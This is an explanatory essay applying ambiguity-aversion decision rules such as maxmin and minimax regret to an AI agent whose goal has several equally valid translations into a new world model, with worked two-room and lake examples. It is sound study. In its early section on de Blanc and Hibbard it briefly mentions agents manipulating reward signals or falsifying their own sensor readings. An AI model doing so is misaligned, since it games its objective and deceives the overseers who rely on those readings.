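# Minimax regret, maxmin, alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity as rules for an AI agent with an ambiguous goal

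## Ambiguous goals and how rules for them are compared

A goal is ambiguous when an agent can restate it in several ways and has no reason to prefer any of them. Decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose when the results of its choices depend on things it does not know, represents the agent's goal as a utility function. This function assigns a number to every state the world might be in, with higher numbers for states that serve the goal better. The possible states and the laws by which one state follows another make up the agent's world model, or ontology. A goal can become ambiguous when the agent adopts a better model. The old utility function covers only the old states, so the agent must translate its goal into the new model before it can plan, and more than one translation may fit.

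Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a decision maker knows what she wants but is unsure of the probabilities of the outcomes or of the effects of a treatment. They have proposed several rules for it, including maxmin, minimax regret, alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity. Here the rules are applied to translated goals, a use their inventors did not have in mind. The rules and the theorems about them come from published work, while the figures below for a two-room world and a project with three translations are calculated from the rules' definitions.

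### From old states to new ones

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it models, describes an ontological crisis as a case where things we value turn out to be missing from better models. It credits the idea to Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has been taught classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent is then given a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic objects, it is unclear how it should score a state.

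One solution is to define utility over the agent's sensor readings, which remain defined whatever model the agent adopts. De Blanc objects that an agent's builders care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reached a similar view because he was concerned about agents that falsify their own sensor readings. His agent first learns a model, then searches it for whatever matches a specification in its goal. In one example the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and the learned model contains exactly one such variable. Hibbard notes that a model might instead contain no match, or several (the case at issue here), and trusts designers to write specifications that avoid this.

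De Blanc's proposal covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and that next state produces a sensor reading. The agent needs a map M from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. For each new state, M gives a probability distribution over old states, so a new state may correspond half to one old state and half to another. The translated utility function is the old one composed with M, so the utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by M's probabilities.

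To choose M, de Blanc introduces a second map N that runs from old states to new ones, and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Start with a new state, carry it into the old model by M, let the old model predict the result of an action, and carry the prediction back by N. The answer should agree with the new model's own prediction. The same should hold for a round trip that begins in the old model, and the sensor readings should agree as well. De Blanc scores each disagreement by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much predictive accuracy is lost by using an approximate distribution in place of the true one; it is zero only if the two coincide. He adds up these divergences over all states and actions, in both directions, and looks for the pair of maps with the lowest total. (The printed formula has a superfluous map in its sensor terms, which leaves the matrices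 with the wrong shapes; de Blanc's prose has them right.)

The total measures how badly each model would do as a substitute for the other. De Blanc deliberately leaves utility out of it, because his first requirement is that the map M depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how the states are labelled. Two models are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching of their states preserves all laws and readings. De Blanc also requires M to be such a matching when the models are isomorphic, and nearly one when they are nearly isomorphic.

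De Blanc's test case is a corridor that the agent first takes to be four squares long. The agent can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts with random maps and makes small improvements until it finds no more. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second new square with the second old one, and the fourth new square with the third old one. It divided the middle square almost evenly between the two inner squares of the old model, with probabilities 0.503 and 0.496. Composing the goal with this map gives utility 1 to the new right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

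De Blanc concedes that one might arguably want the agent to stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than the agent had thought. The sensors count against this reading. A map that sent the fourth new square to the old right end with certainty would predict that the agent sees the end of the corridor there. The agent never does, and the penalty for a certain prediction that always fails is infinite. De Blanc's map gives less clear results for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give utility 1 to the fourth new square and 0.496 to the middle one. De Blanc does not work out this case, but it follows from his matrix.

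The hill-climbing also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves but that may not be the best overall. De Blanc prints only the best one, so readers cannot tell whether the others would have sent the agent somewhere else. An agent's choice of translation could therefore depend on where its search began. More searching would fix this, as long as one map has a lower total than the rest.

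### Two rooms that look alike

Sometimes no map between an agent's old and new models settles what its goal becomes. For example, the old model might have two rooms that look exactly the same and two actions: "stay" leaves the agent where it is, and "switch" takes it to the other room. The old utility function gives 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2. The agent now adopts a new model with the same two actions and two rooms, a and b, which also look exactly the same.

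One translation matches a with room 1 and b with room 2, and another does the reverse. Under either translation, staying leaves the agent in the same room, switching moves it to the other, and the view never changes. Every divergence is zero, the lowest possible value, so both translations are perfect by de Blanc's standard. But the first turns the goal "be in room 1" into "be in a", and the second turns it into "be in b".

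No third map ties with these two. The agent can predict "stay" without error only if mapping a room to the old model and back always returns the same room, which requires a one-to-one matching. A map that sends each new room to either old room with probability one half does much worse. It predicts an even chance where the outcome is certain, which adds one bit of error for each combination of room, action and direction. With two of each, the total is eight bits. The criterion therefore requires a one-to-one matching but does not determine which one.

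If the agent believed it was in room 1 when it changed models, it could break the tie by matching its present position with room 1. De Blanc's criterion does not use such knowledge, since it compares only the laws and the sensor readings, and an agent that had no idea which room it was in would have none to use. The two models in this example are the same except for their names, but the point also applies to larger models. Whenever some rearrangement of the new states leaves all laws and readings intact, applying it before M gives another map with the same total. The translated goal stays the same only if the rearranged states already had equal utility. The corridor avoids this problem because its two ends look different and "left" and "right" are fixed actions, so reversing it would change a prediction.

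Statisticians meet the same limit when they infer hidden states from data. A theorem in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) shows that when a system moves among hidden states and emits a reading from each, the distribution of three consecutive readings determines the system's laws, up to a swap of the states' labels. A goal that identifies a state by its typical readings could still pick out the right state after such a swap, as long as those readings are distinctive. *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2015) assumes, among other things, that the states' distributions of readings are linearly independent, which rules out two states with the same distribution. The rooms violate that assumption because they look the same, so a description of room 1's appearance also fits room 2.

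*Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) studies the standard model of an agent that acts step by step for rewards. It defines a relabelling as a one-to-one renaming of states and actions that preserves both the transitions and the rewards, and proves that the best policies carry over under it. Swapping the rooms preserves the transitions but moves the reward from one room to the other, so the swap is harmless for prediction but can reverse what the agent should do. Later formal work may narrow the choice of translation by adding conditions. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a translation between ontologies is a linear map, as de Blanc's is, and one result concerns translations that are also compatible with a model of a human's beliefs. If those beliefs distinguish the rooms, they would determine which translation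 to use. If they do not, several translations remain, and the translation set contains all those that the agent cannot rule out.

### Risk and ambiguity

De Blanc's map divides the middle square of the corridor between two old squares with stated probabilities, which the agent can use to take an average. For the two rooms there are two maps, and neither has a stated probability. Economists and philosophers call the first case risk and the second ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) defines a prospect as risky if its outcomes occur with known probabilities and ambiguous if those probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

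Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, trace the distinction between known and unknown probabilities to 1921 works by the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. Keynes later gave roulette as a case where one can calculate the probabilities, and the prospect of a European war as one where "we simply do not know". The best-known evidence that people treat the two kinds of case differently comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all black or white. One has 50 of each colour, and the player isn't told the mix in the other. The player chooses an urn and a colour, and wins a prize if a ball of that colour is drawn. Many people do not care which colour they bet on but strongly prefer the urn with the known mix. No single probability of drawing white from the unknown urn explains this preference, because whatever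 that probability is, at least one colour there is at least as good a bet as either colour in the known urn.

Ambiguity does not require total ignorance. Gilboa and Marinacci also entered the medical details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker, John, into five online heart-disease risk calculators run by reputable institutions. The estimates of his risk over the next ten years ranged from 25 to 53 per cent, so John has plenty of expert opinion but no agreed probability. An agent might likewise have several respectable ways to weight its translations and no reason to choose one over the others. People have long disagreed about whether it should pick a set of weights anyway. Minimax regret and maxmin use no weights, alpha-maxmin needs only one number for the agent's caution, and smooth ambiguity requires a full set of weights.

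### Treating a translation as an unknown state of the world

In the economists' set-up, a decision maker chooses from a list of options without knowing which of several states of the world is the true one, and each option has a payoff in each state. In *Model Uncertainty*, Marinacci (2015) assumes that the decision maker also does not know which probability model governs events. Marinacci first computes an option's expected utility under each model and then asks how to combine the results. In one of his examples, winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, and a one-euro bet on the home football team has an expected utility of 1/5 under the model for rain, 1/2 under the model for cloud and 7/10 under the model for sun. Calculating these three values does not require assigning probabilities to the weather.

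Translations can take the place of his models. Let p(s | a) be the probability, in the new world model, that option a leads to state s, and let u_t(s) be the utility of s under translation t. The payoff of a under t is then

U_t(a) = Σ_s p(s | a) · u_t(s).

In Marinacci's version, one utility function applies throughout and the probabilities differ from model to model, whereas here the agent has one set of probabilities and the utilities differ between translations. The rules are calculated the same way in both cases, because they all start from a table of payoffs. But the translations don't come with a shared unit of utility, so comparing payoffs across them requires an assumption that economists rarely have to state.

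The reason for keeping several candidates is also similar. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises selecting one hypothesis when the data fit many. He quotes Milton Friedman's advice that the choice among equally supported hypotheses must be partly arbitrary, with simplicity as a guide, and replies that nobody has shown that choosing this way leads to good decisions. Manski would have the planner keep all the theories consistent with the evidence and apply a reasonable criterion to the whole set. For the two rooms, simplicity cannot guide the choice, because neither matching is simpler than the other.

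Five criteria come into the comparison, the last of them as a benchmark:

- Under maxmin, the agent chooses the option whose value under its worst translation is highest.
- Under minimax regret, it chooses the option whose largest regret over the translation set is smallest, where regret is the value it gives up by not taking the best option for a given translation.
- Under alpha-maxmin, it ranks options by alpha times their worst value plus (1 minus alpha) times their best, with alpha always the weight on the worst.
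- Under smooth ambiguity, it puts weights on the translations and averages a concave function phi of each option's value, so that losses count for more than equal gains.
- Under expected value over translations, it puts weights on the translations and averages the values themselves, with no extra caution.

*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) describes smooth ambiguity as a twofold expectation, in which the decision maker averages within each model, applies phi to each average, and then averages across models. If phi is a straight line, the second average adds no caution and the result is expected value.

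### A project with three translations

The rooms example is too symmetrical to tell the rules apart in much detail, so a second case is needed. Suppose an agent manages a lake, and its old model had a single variable for the lake's health. Its new model has separate variables for fish, clear water and native plants. These three rose and fell together in the past, so each fits the old variable equally well. The agent can now carry out a restocking project. Done in full, the project is worth +10 under translation A, where health means fish, +4 under B, where it means clear water, and −5 under C, where it means native plants. Leaving the lake alone is worth 0 under all three.

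The agent may also do part of the project, a share x from 0 to 1. Doing a share x is worth 10x under A, 4x under B and −5x under C. Such shares are common in the economics of uncertainty. Marinacci's examples include an investor who puts a fraction of her wealth into a risky asset and a health official who gives a treatment to a fraction of the patients.

The rules are compared by the action they permit, meaning the size of x each rule selects and when x is above 0, and by their regret under each translation. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) describes regret as an action's "degree of suboptimality" in a given state, and *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes it as the loss of welfare compared with the best action in that state. For the project, the best share is 1 under A or B and 0 under C, so regret is 10(1 − x) under A, 4(1 − x) under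 B and 5x under C.

| Share x | Value under A | Value under B | Value under C | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2 | −2.5 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Inaction shows no loss in the value columns, but it has the largest regret of any choice in the table if A is right, so the comparison needs regret as well as value. Action permitted measures how far a rule lets the agent go before the ambiguity is resolved. More of it is not necessarily better, since under C every bit of the project does damage. Judging rules by their largest regret favors minimax regret, which is designed to keep that figure small. It is fairer to report each rule's regret under each translation separately.

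Expected value shows how the measures work. With weights a, b and c on the three translations, a share x is worth x(10a + 4b − 5c). The bracket does not depend on x, so the agent does the whole project if the bracket is positive and none of it if the bracket is negative. With equal weights, the bracket is +3. If A and B always have equal weight, the agent does the whole project while the weight on C is below 7/12, a little over 58 per cent, and none of it above that. If it does the whole project and C is right, its regret is 5. If it does none of it, its regret is 10 if A is right and 4 if B is right.

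These figures rest on three assumptions. The first is that value is linear in x, so half the project brings half the benefit and half the damage, with no fixed costs or diminishing returns. With fixed costs, a small share could be bad under every translation. The second is that inaction is neutral, which fails if the lake is already deteriorating and will get worse unless the agent acts. The third is that the three translations share a common scale, so a loss of 5 under C is half as large as a gain of 10 under A. De Blanc's method does not supply a scale for comparing a translation about fish with one about plants, and the numbers here are stipulated.

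In the rooms example, the conflict is over what to pursue. Suppose the agent spends a share x of its time in room a. That is worth x under one translation and 1 − x under the other, with regrets of 1 − x and x. The two values add up to 1, so any gain under one translation is an equal loss under the other. Staying put is worth 1 or 0 depending on the translation, because the agent is already in one of the rooms, so it is not a neutral option. A cautious agent can do no better than divide its time. In the project example, more is better under both A and B, and the conflict is over whether to act at all. Caution can bring the agent to a halt only in this example, where inaction is harmless whichever translation is right.

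## Maxmin, which judges an option by its worst translation

Maxmin stops the lake project altogether. Every share x of the restocking has its lowest value, −5x, under translation C, and that figure is highest at x = 0. The agent leaves the lake alone and forfeits 10 if A is right and 4 if B is right. In general it chooses the option a with the highest

V(a) = min_t U_t(a),

the lowest of its payoffs over the translation set. The formula contains no weights, and an option's values under every translation but its worst drop out of it.

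### The preferences behind the rule

Choosing by the worst case is older than the economics of ambiguity. The statistician Abraham Wald thought it reasonable, in 1950, for an experimenter who has no prior distribution or does not know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a paper they published in its final form in 1989, worked out what a person's preferences must be like for her to choose this way. They consider acts, each of which assigns a lottery over outcomes to every state of the world. The decision maker has a utility function u and a set K of probability distributions over the states, and she values an act f at

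J(f) = min_{P ∈ K} E_P[u(f)],

the lowest expected utility that any distribution in K gives it. This accounts for Ellsberg's urns. If the player thinks the unknown urn could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 white balls, her chance of winning a bet on either colour there may be as low as 40 per cent, so she prefers the urn with a known 50.

If translations replace states and K contains every way of dividing the weight among them, J reduces to V, because an average is lowest when all the weight falls on the worst translation. But K can be smaller. Suppose it contains only the divisions that give C at most a third of the weight. The worst of these for restocking puts 2/3 on B and 1/3 on C, and the full project is then worth 4 × 2/3 − 5 × 1/3 = 1, so the agent carries it out. It would do so for any ceiling on C's weight below 4/9. The strict form of maxmin used here suits an agent that cannot justify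 any ceiling.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their formula from six conditions. Four are conventional: the ranking of acts is complete and transitive, it has no sudden jumps, an act ranks at least as high as another if its result is at least as good in every state, and the decision maker strictly prefers at least one act to another. The other two concern mixtures of acts. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives f's result with probability α and g's with probability 1 − α, where α is strictly between 0 and 1.

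- Uncertainty aversion: if f ~ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f. Someone who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.
- Certainty independence: f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h, for every constant act h. Diluting two acts equally with something that has the same result in every state never changes which is better.

The rooms illustrate uncertainty aversion. The agent is indifferent between spending all its time in room a and spending it all in room b. Either room alone may be worth 0, but dividing the time evenly is worth 1/2 under both translations, so a cautious agent prefers to divide it. The standard independence axiom of expected utility theory rules out this preference. Under that axiom h can be any act, so the agent must stay indifferent when a and b are each mixed half and half with b. Mixing b with itself gives b, so an even division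 would be no better than b alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the standard axiom ignores hedging. They restrict h to constant acts, which cannot hedge anything, and add that people can picture mixtures with constant acts more easily.

Certainty independence explains why the lake agent doesn't settle for a small share of the project. Inaction is constant because it is worth 0 under every translation, and doing a share x of the project has the same value as mixing the whole project with inaction. An agent that prefers inaction to the whole project must therefore prefer it to any share, even a tenth. With one project, a neutral alternative and value linear in x, a maxmin agent with a strict preference does the whole project or none of it.

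By the theorem, a ranking meets the first five conditions (all but the ban on general indifference) if and only if some u and some closed, convex K produce it through J. The sixth condition makes K unique. This assumes one utility function for every state. With rival translations, "the same result in every state" has to mean the same number under each translation, which makes sense only if the translations share a scale. The axioms therefore support maxmin over translations once someone has stipulated that scale, but they don't help find it.

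### A guaranteed floor

If the right translation is in its set, a maxmin agent knows in advance that the expected value of its choice is at least V(a), and no other option has a higher minimum. Designers who worry more about disasters than about missed opportunities have a reason to want this guarantee.

Maxmin's choice also does not depend on weights, so a designer has none to defend. The expected-value agent's choice depended on whether the weight on C was below 7/12, so its designer would have to justify a weight of 55 per cent rather than 60. It is hard to see what evidence could do that when the translations fit the old goal equally well.

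The argument for maxmin is strongest where a wrong goal could do irreversible harm. Suppose the new fish would wipe out the native plants for good, making the project worth −500 under C. An expected-value agent with 1 per cent of its weight on C, and the rest split evenly, would still go ahead, since 0.99 × 7 − 0.01 × 500 is about +1.9. A maxmin agent would refuse however small the weight on C was, so mistakes about the weights cannot lead it to destroy the plants. But the rule takes no account of how grave the harm is. If the project were worth −0.01 under C and the lake recovered by the following spring, the agent would still turn it down. The risk of irreversible harm therefore justifies worst-case choice for some decisions, but leaves open how the agent should make the rest.

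### What it takes to move the agent

In the rooms example, maxmin has the agent alternate between the rooms, which secures half of the achievable value whichever translation is right. Staying where it is has a worst-case value of 0, so maxmin does not favor inaction here.

The lake agent does nothing because inaction has the best worst case. When inaction is worth 0 under every translation, the agent chooses it if each alternative is worth less than 0 under at least one translation, which can differ between alternatives. Gains under other translations cannot outweigh that loss, so the agent would still do nothing if restocking were worth 10,000 under A.

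Maxmin can accept a combination of projects even when it rejects each one separately. Suppose the agent could also plant native species along the shore, which is worth −2 under A, −1 under B and +6 under C, and that the values of the two projects add up.

| Option | A | B | C | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restocking alone | 10 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Planting alone | −2 | −1 | 6 | −2 |
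| Both in full | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All the planting, 7/9 of the restocking | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

An agent using maxmin rejects either project by itself but accepts both together, and the best mix by this rule has slightly less restocking than planting. The agent would therefore miss a worthwhile combination if it considered the projects one at a time.

If the agent can mix its options freely, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that inaction is a maxmin choice if and only if some single set of weights on the translations gives every available option an expected value of zero or less. When restocking is the only alternative to inaction, putting all the weight on C meets this condition. Once planting is also available, no such weights exist, because any weights that give restocking an expected value of zero or less give planting a positive one. Adding options can therefore make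 a maxmin agent more active, as long as the new options do well under the translations where the old ones do badly.

James Dow and Sérgio Werlang found a similar inaction in financial markets, in a 1992 article on uncertainty aversion and portfolio choice. Suppose the distributions an investor takes seriously put an asset's expected payoff anywhere between 90 and 110. If she buys at a price p, her worst expected gain is 90 − p, so she buys only below 90. If she sells the asset short, her worst expected gain is p − 110, so she sells only above 110. At any price in between, she does neither. A risk-neutral investor with a single distribution would trade at every price except the expected payoff.

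The lake example has a similar range. Someone would have to pay the agent more than 5 to restock the lake. If the fish were already there, and removing them would reverse the signs of the three values, someone would have to pay it more than 10 to remove them. Between these limits, the agent leaves the lake as it finds it. This looks more like attachment to the present state than protection of the lake, and it depends on giving the present state a value of zero under every translation.

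### Deciding before the evidence comes in

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) shows that evidence may make no difference to the choice under maxmin. A policy maker chooses the share x of a population that will receive a new policy. Her welfare is xW(1, θ) + (1 − x)W(0, θ), where θ is the unknown state of the world, W(1, θ) is the welfare if everyone receives the policy and W(0, θ) is the welfare under the status quo. She observes data with normally distributed noise. Different states can produce the same distribution of data, so even unlimited data may leave her unsure whether the policy helps. A decision rule specifies which share to choose for each possible set of data.

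Let U(θ) = W(1, θ) − W(0, θ) be the benefit of the policy. Their Theorem 2 assumes that U(θ) ≤ 0 for at least one θ, and that

inf_θ W(0, θ) = inf_{θ: U(θ) ≤ 0} W(0, θ).

Here inf means the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum when there is one. Under these conditions, keeping the status quo whatever the data show is maxmin optimal. In any state where the policy does not help, no rule can do better than the status quo, so the worst case of every rule is at most the right-hand side of the equation. The status quo guarantees the left-hand side, and the condition makes the two sides equal.

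The lake meets the condition, because inaction is worth 0 under every translation and restocking does harm under C. The condition would fail if inaction were at its worst under a translation where action would help. Suppose the lake is deteriorating, so that inaction is worth −8 under A, −1 under B and 0 under C, while the full project is still worth 10, 4 and −5. Doing a share x of the project is then worth −8 + 18x under A and −5x under C, and the worst case is least bad where the two are equal, at x = 8/23. The maxmin agent now does about a third of the project, because inaction also risks a bad outcome.

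The theorem shows that ignoring the data is optimal, but other plans may be equally good. Suppose a perfectly reliable test would tell the lake agent which translation is right, without reducing any payoff. The plan "restock unless the answer is C" is worth 10, 4 and 0 under A, B and C, and the plan "never restock" is worth 0 under all three. Both have a worst case of 0, so maxmin ranks them equally, although the first is better under A and B and no worse under C. If taking the test reduced the payoffs even slightly, the agent should decline it under maxmin, and any chance of error under C would also favour never restocking. This problem comes from applying the rule to plans made before the evidence arrives. If the agent has already learned that C is wrong, its translation set shrinks to A and B, and under maxmin it should do the whole project.

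This is the charge of ultra-pessimism, which Montiel Olea and colleagues trace to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Savage objected that a rule based only on the worst case can make evidence worthless, and he suggested minimax regret instead. Manski's *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) gives an example. A planner knows how well off people are under the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1, and everyone votes honestly on whether to replace it. Votes show which policy each person prefers but not by how much. Suppose everyone now has a utility of 0.3 and 90 per cent vote for the new policy. By Manski's formula, the new policy's average utility lies between 0.27 and 0.93. Because 0.27 is less than 0.3, a maxmin planner keeps the status quo. She would do the same if 99 per cent voted for change, because the lower limit is below the present level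 as long as anyone votes against. Keeping the status quo could mean missing a gain of up to 0.63 in average utility, while replacing it could lower average utility by at most 0.03.

The fact that no rule beats maxmin in every state is only a weak defence of it. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in their setting, when the data leave the sign of the benefit open over some range, every decision rule has this property, however odd it is. Whether minimax regret can be just as pessimistic in some problems is debated, but they conclude that for realistic sets of states the worry is more pressing for maxmin. When the welfare of both options is unknown and could be arbitrarily bad, every rule is typically maxmin optimal, so the criterion offers no guidance.

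### Even division when everything is ambiguous

In the cases so far, maxmin favours inaction because inaction has a known value. A result from finance shows what can happen when every option is ambiguous. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, consider an investor who must divide a fixed sum among N assets. She has a best guess about the joint distribution of losses, but she also takes seriously every distribution within a Kantorovich distance κ of it. This distance measures how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. She chooses the portfolio w with the lowest worst-case risk across these distributions.

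For a broad class of risk measures, that worst-case risk equals

R(w) + cκ‖w‖,

where R(w) is the portfolio's risk under her best guess, c is a constant and ‖w‖ measures how concentrated the portfolio is. In the simplest version, ‖w‖ is the size of the largest holding. An imaginary adversary has a budget κ for worsening the returns, and does most damage by spending it all on the biggest holding. Dividing the money evenly keeps the biggest holding as small as possible. As κ grows the second term comes to dominate, and the best portfolio approaches 1/N in each asset.

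Pflug and colleagues tested this on weekly returns from 2007 to 2010 for seven assets, including shares, government bonds, property and gold. When the investor minimised her average loss in the worst part of the distribution, even division became exactly optimal at κ = 0.026, well below the 0.0734 at which their theorem guarantees it. They claim that even division can be a rational response to a poor model, and that this may explain why elaborate strategies often fail to beat it, but they do not recommend it to investors in general.

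*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the result to charitable giving. If keeping the money is one of N equally ambiguous options, it should receive only 1/N of the total, which the post presents as an argument against paralysis. A commenter asked whether the result depends on risk aversion. The formula suggests that it does not, because the second term still penalises concentration when c = 1, the value for an investor who cares only about her expected loss. The result depends more on the adversary having a single budget for all the assets together. If the adversary could worsen every asset by κ at once, an investor with no negative positions would lose κ however she divided her money, so dividing it evenly would have no advantage.

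The two rooms fit this pattern well. Whichever translation is right, one room is good and the other is worthless, so maxmin divides the agent's time evenly. The lake does not fit, because inaction there has a known value that the adversary cannot change. If the investor could put her money into an asset with a certain return of 0, only her other holdings would count towards the second term, and as κ grew she would move everything into the safe asset. High ambiguity would then produce the paralysis that the post aims to avoid. The title *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximisation under high model ambiguity* (Carassus and Wiesel, 2025) states a related result, and where an agent is free to invest nothing, the strategy with the smallest norm is to invest nothing. Whether even division answers the charge of ultra-pessimism therefore depends on whether inaction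 is ambiguous, as it is for a deteriorating lake.

### Pessimistic agents that learn

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel defend worst-case choice on different grounds in their theory of infra-Bayesianism. An agent that is smaller than its world cannot hold a complete model of it, so its hypotheses describe some of the world's regularities and leave the rest open. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent values a policy by its lowest expected utility over the set. This secures as much expected utility as the regularities can guarantee, however the rest of the world behaves. The agent can use data to learn which hypotheses hold. In the theory's basic form, the utility function is known and the ambiguity is about the environment.

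*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) limits the pessimism by limiting the set of models. Its agent starts with prior weights on a countable class of world models and updates them by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes models in order, from the most probable down, until their combined share of the total weight exceeds β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. The agent considers only the most probable model when β is near 0 and guards against remote possibilities when β is near 1.

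The agent also has a mentor, which may be a human or a trusted policy. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current weights, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero. The agent therefore defers to the mentor in situations where a plain maxmin agent would halt.

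Their first main result is that, with probability 1, the long-run value of the agent's own policy is at least that of the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the agent learns to choose the action with the higher reward more than half the time. The result matters because earlier attempts at worst-case learning had a poor record. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

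Their other main result concerns safety. Take any event E that has never happened, and that a computer could detect within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor chooses the action, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world model μ, and c_E · w(μ) is the prior weight of a second model that makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, then predicts zero reward for ever. No evidence gathered before E can distinguish the two models. If β is high enough to keep the second model in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else or defers. The designers never have to define E, but the agent may have to be very pessimistic. If the second model has a prior weight of one in a thousand, a guarantee of 99 per cent needs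 a β of 0.99999. It is also an idealised agent that no computer could run for a rich class of models, and the performance result gives no limit on how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor.

Applying β to translations would soften the lake agent's veto. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 0.75, the agent considers only A and B and does the whole project. With β = 0.85, it must also consider C, and does nothing. This approach requires the weights that maxmin was supposed to avoid, and a small change in β can switch the agent from doing the whole project to doing nothing.

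The theorems themselves do not apply here. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent observes a reward at every step and that the true world model is in its class. The agent is uncertain about how the world will respond, and with experience its leading models come to predict what happens. An agent with several translations may predict everything it will ever observe and still not know which states are good. In the two-room example, it sees the same view wherever it goes and receives no reward from which it could learn that room a was the right one.

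## Minimax regret, which limits the largest shortfall

An agent that follows minimax regret carries out two thirds of the restocking. This is the rule that Savage suggested in place of maxmin, and Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier later used it for agents whose reward function is only partly known. The agent finds the best available value under each translation, works out how far each option falls short of it, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. In symbols, it chooses the option a with the lowest

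R(a) = max_t [max_b U_t(b) − U_t(a)],

where b stands for any available option.

For the lake, a share x has a regret of 10(1 − x) under A, 4(1 − x) under B and 5x under C. The agent can ignore B, because the regret under B is never above the regret under A. More restocking lowers the regret under A and raises it under C. These two regrets are equal at x = 2/3, where each is 10/3, and any other share makes one of them larger. Two thirds of the project is worth 6.67 under A, 2.67 under B and −3.33 under C.

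Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, write maxmin and minimax regret in the same form. Under both rules, the agent subtracts a benchmark from each option's value in each state and chooses the option whose lowest result is highest. The benchmark is zero for maxmin and the best value available in that state for minimax regret.

The agent's choice therefore depends only on differences between options under the same translation. In the deteriorating lake, where inaction is worth −8, −1 and 0 under A, B and C, the full project beats inaction by 18 under A and by 5 under B, and loses to it by 5 under C. The regrets under A and C are now equal when the agent does 18/23 of the project, so it chooses that share, while a maxmin agent does 8/23. Minimax regret needs a common unit across translations, though not a common zero point. If every figure under C were twice as large, the share in the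 original example would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Measuring regret as a proportion of what is at stake under each translation would avoid this, but only by assuming that the translations' stakes are equally important.

### Near the best under every translation

The main argument for the rule is that it keeps the agent's choice close to the best one, whichever translation is right. Manski (2023), in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, says that a decision rule with small maximum regret is "uniformly near-optimal across all states". Minimax regret limits how much the agent forfeits, whereas maxmin makes the worst outcome it could get as good as possible.

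How close the agent gets to the best result depends on the problem. In the lake example, no share brings the largest regret below 10/3, which is a third of what the agent could have gained under A. The agent also does 10/3 worth of damage if C is right, whereas a maxmin agent would do none. Minimax regret treats a missed gain of 5 and an inflicted loss of 5 as equally bad. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski 2009) defends this symmetry. Manski sees no intrinsic reason for a planner to worry more about adopting a bad policy than about missing a good one, although policy makers commonly keep the status quo unless there is strong evidence for an innovation. Designers who think it worse to harm a lake than to fail to improve it would disagree, and they would have to build that view into the utilities.

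Unlike maxmin, minimax regret depends on how much is at stake. If restocking were worth −0.01 under C, the agent would do 99.9 per cent of it, and if it were worth −500, the agent would do about 2 per cent. Even 2 per cent could be too much if a few new fish would wipe out the native plants. In that case a small share does nearly as much harm as a large one, so value is no longer linear in x. If the project is in effect all or nothing, the agent turns it down, because a possible regret of 500 is larger than one of 10.

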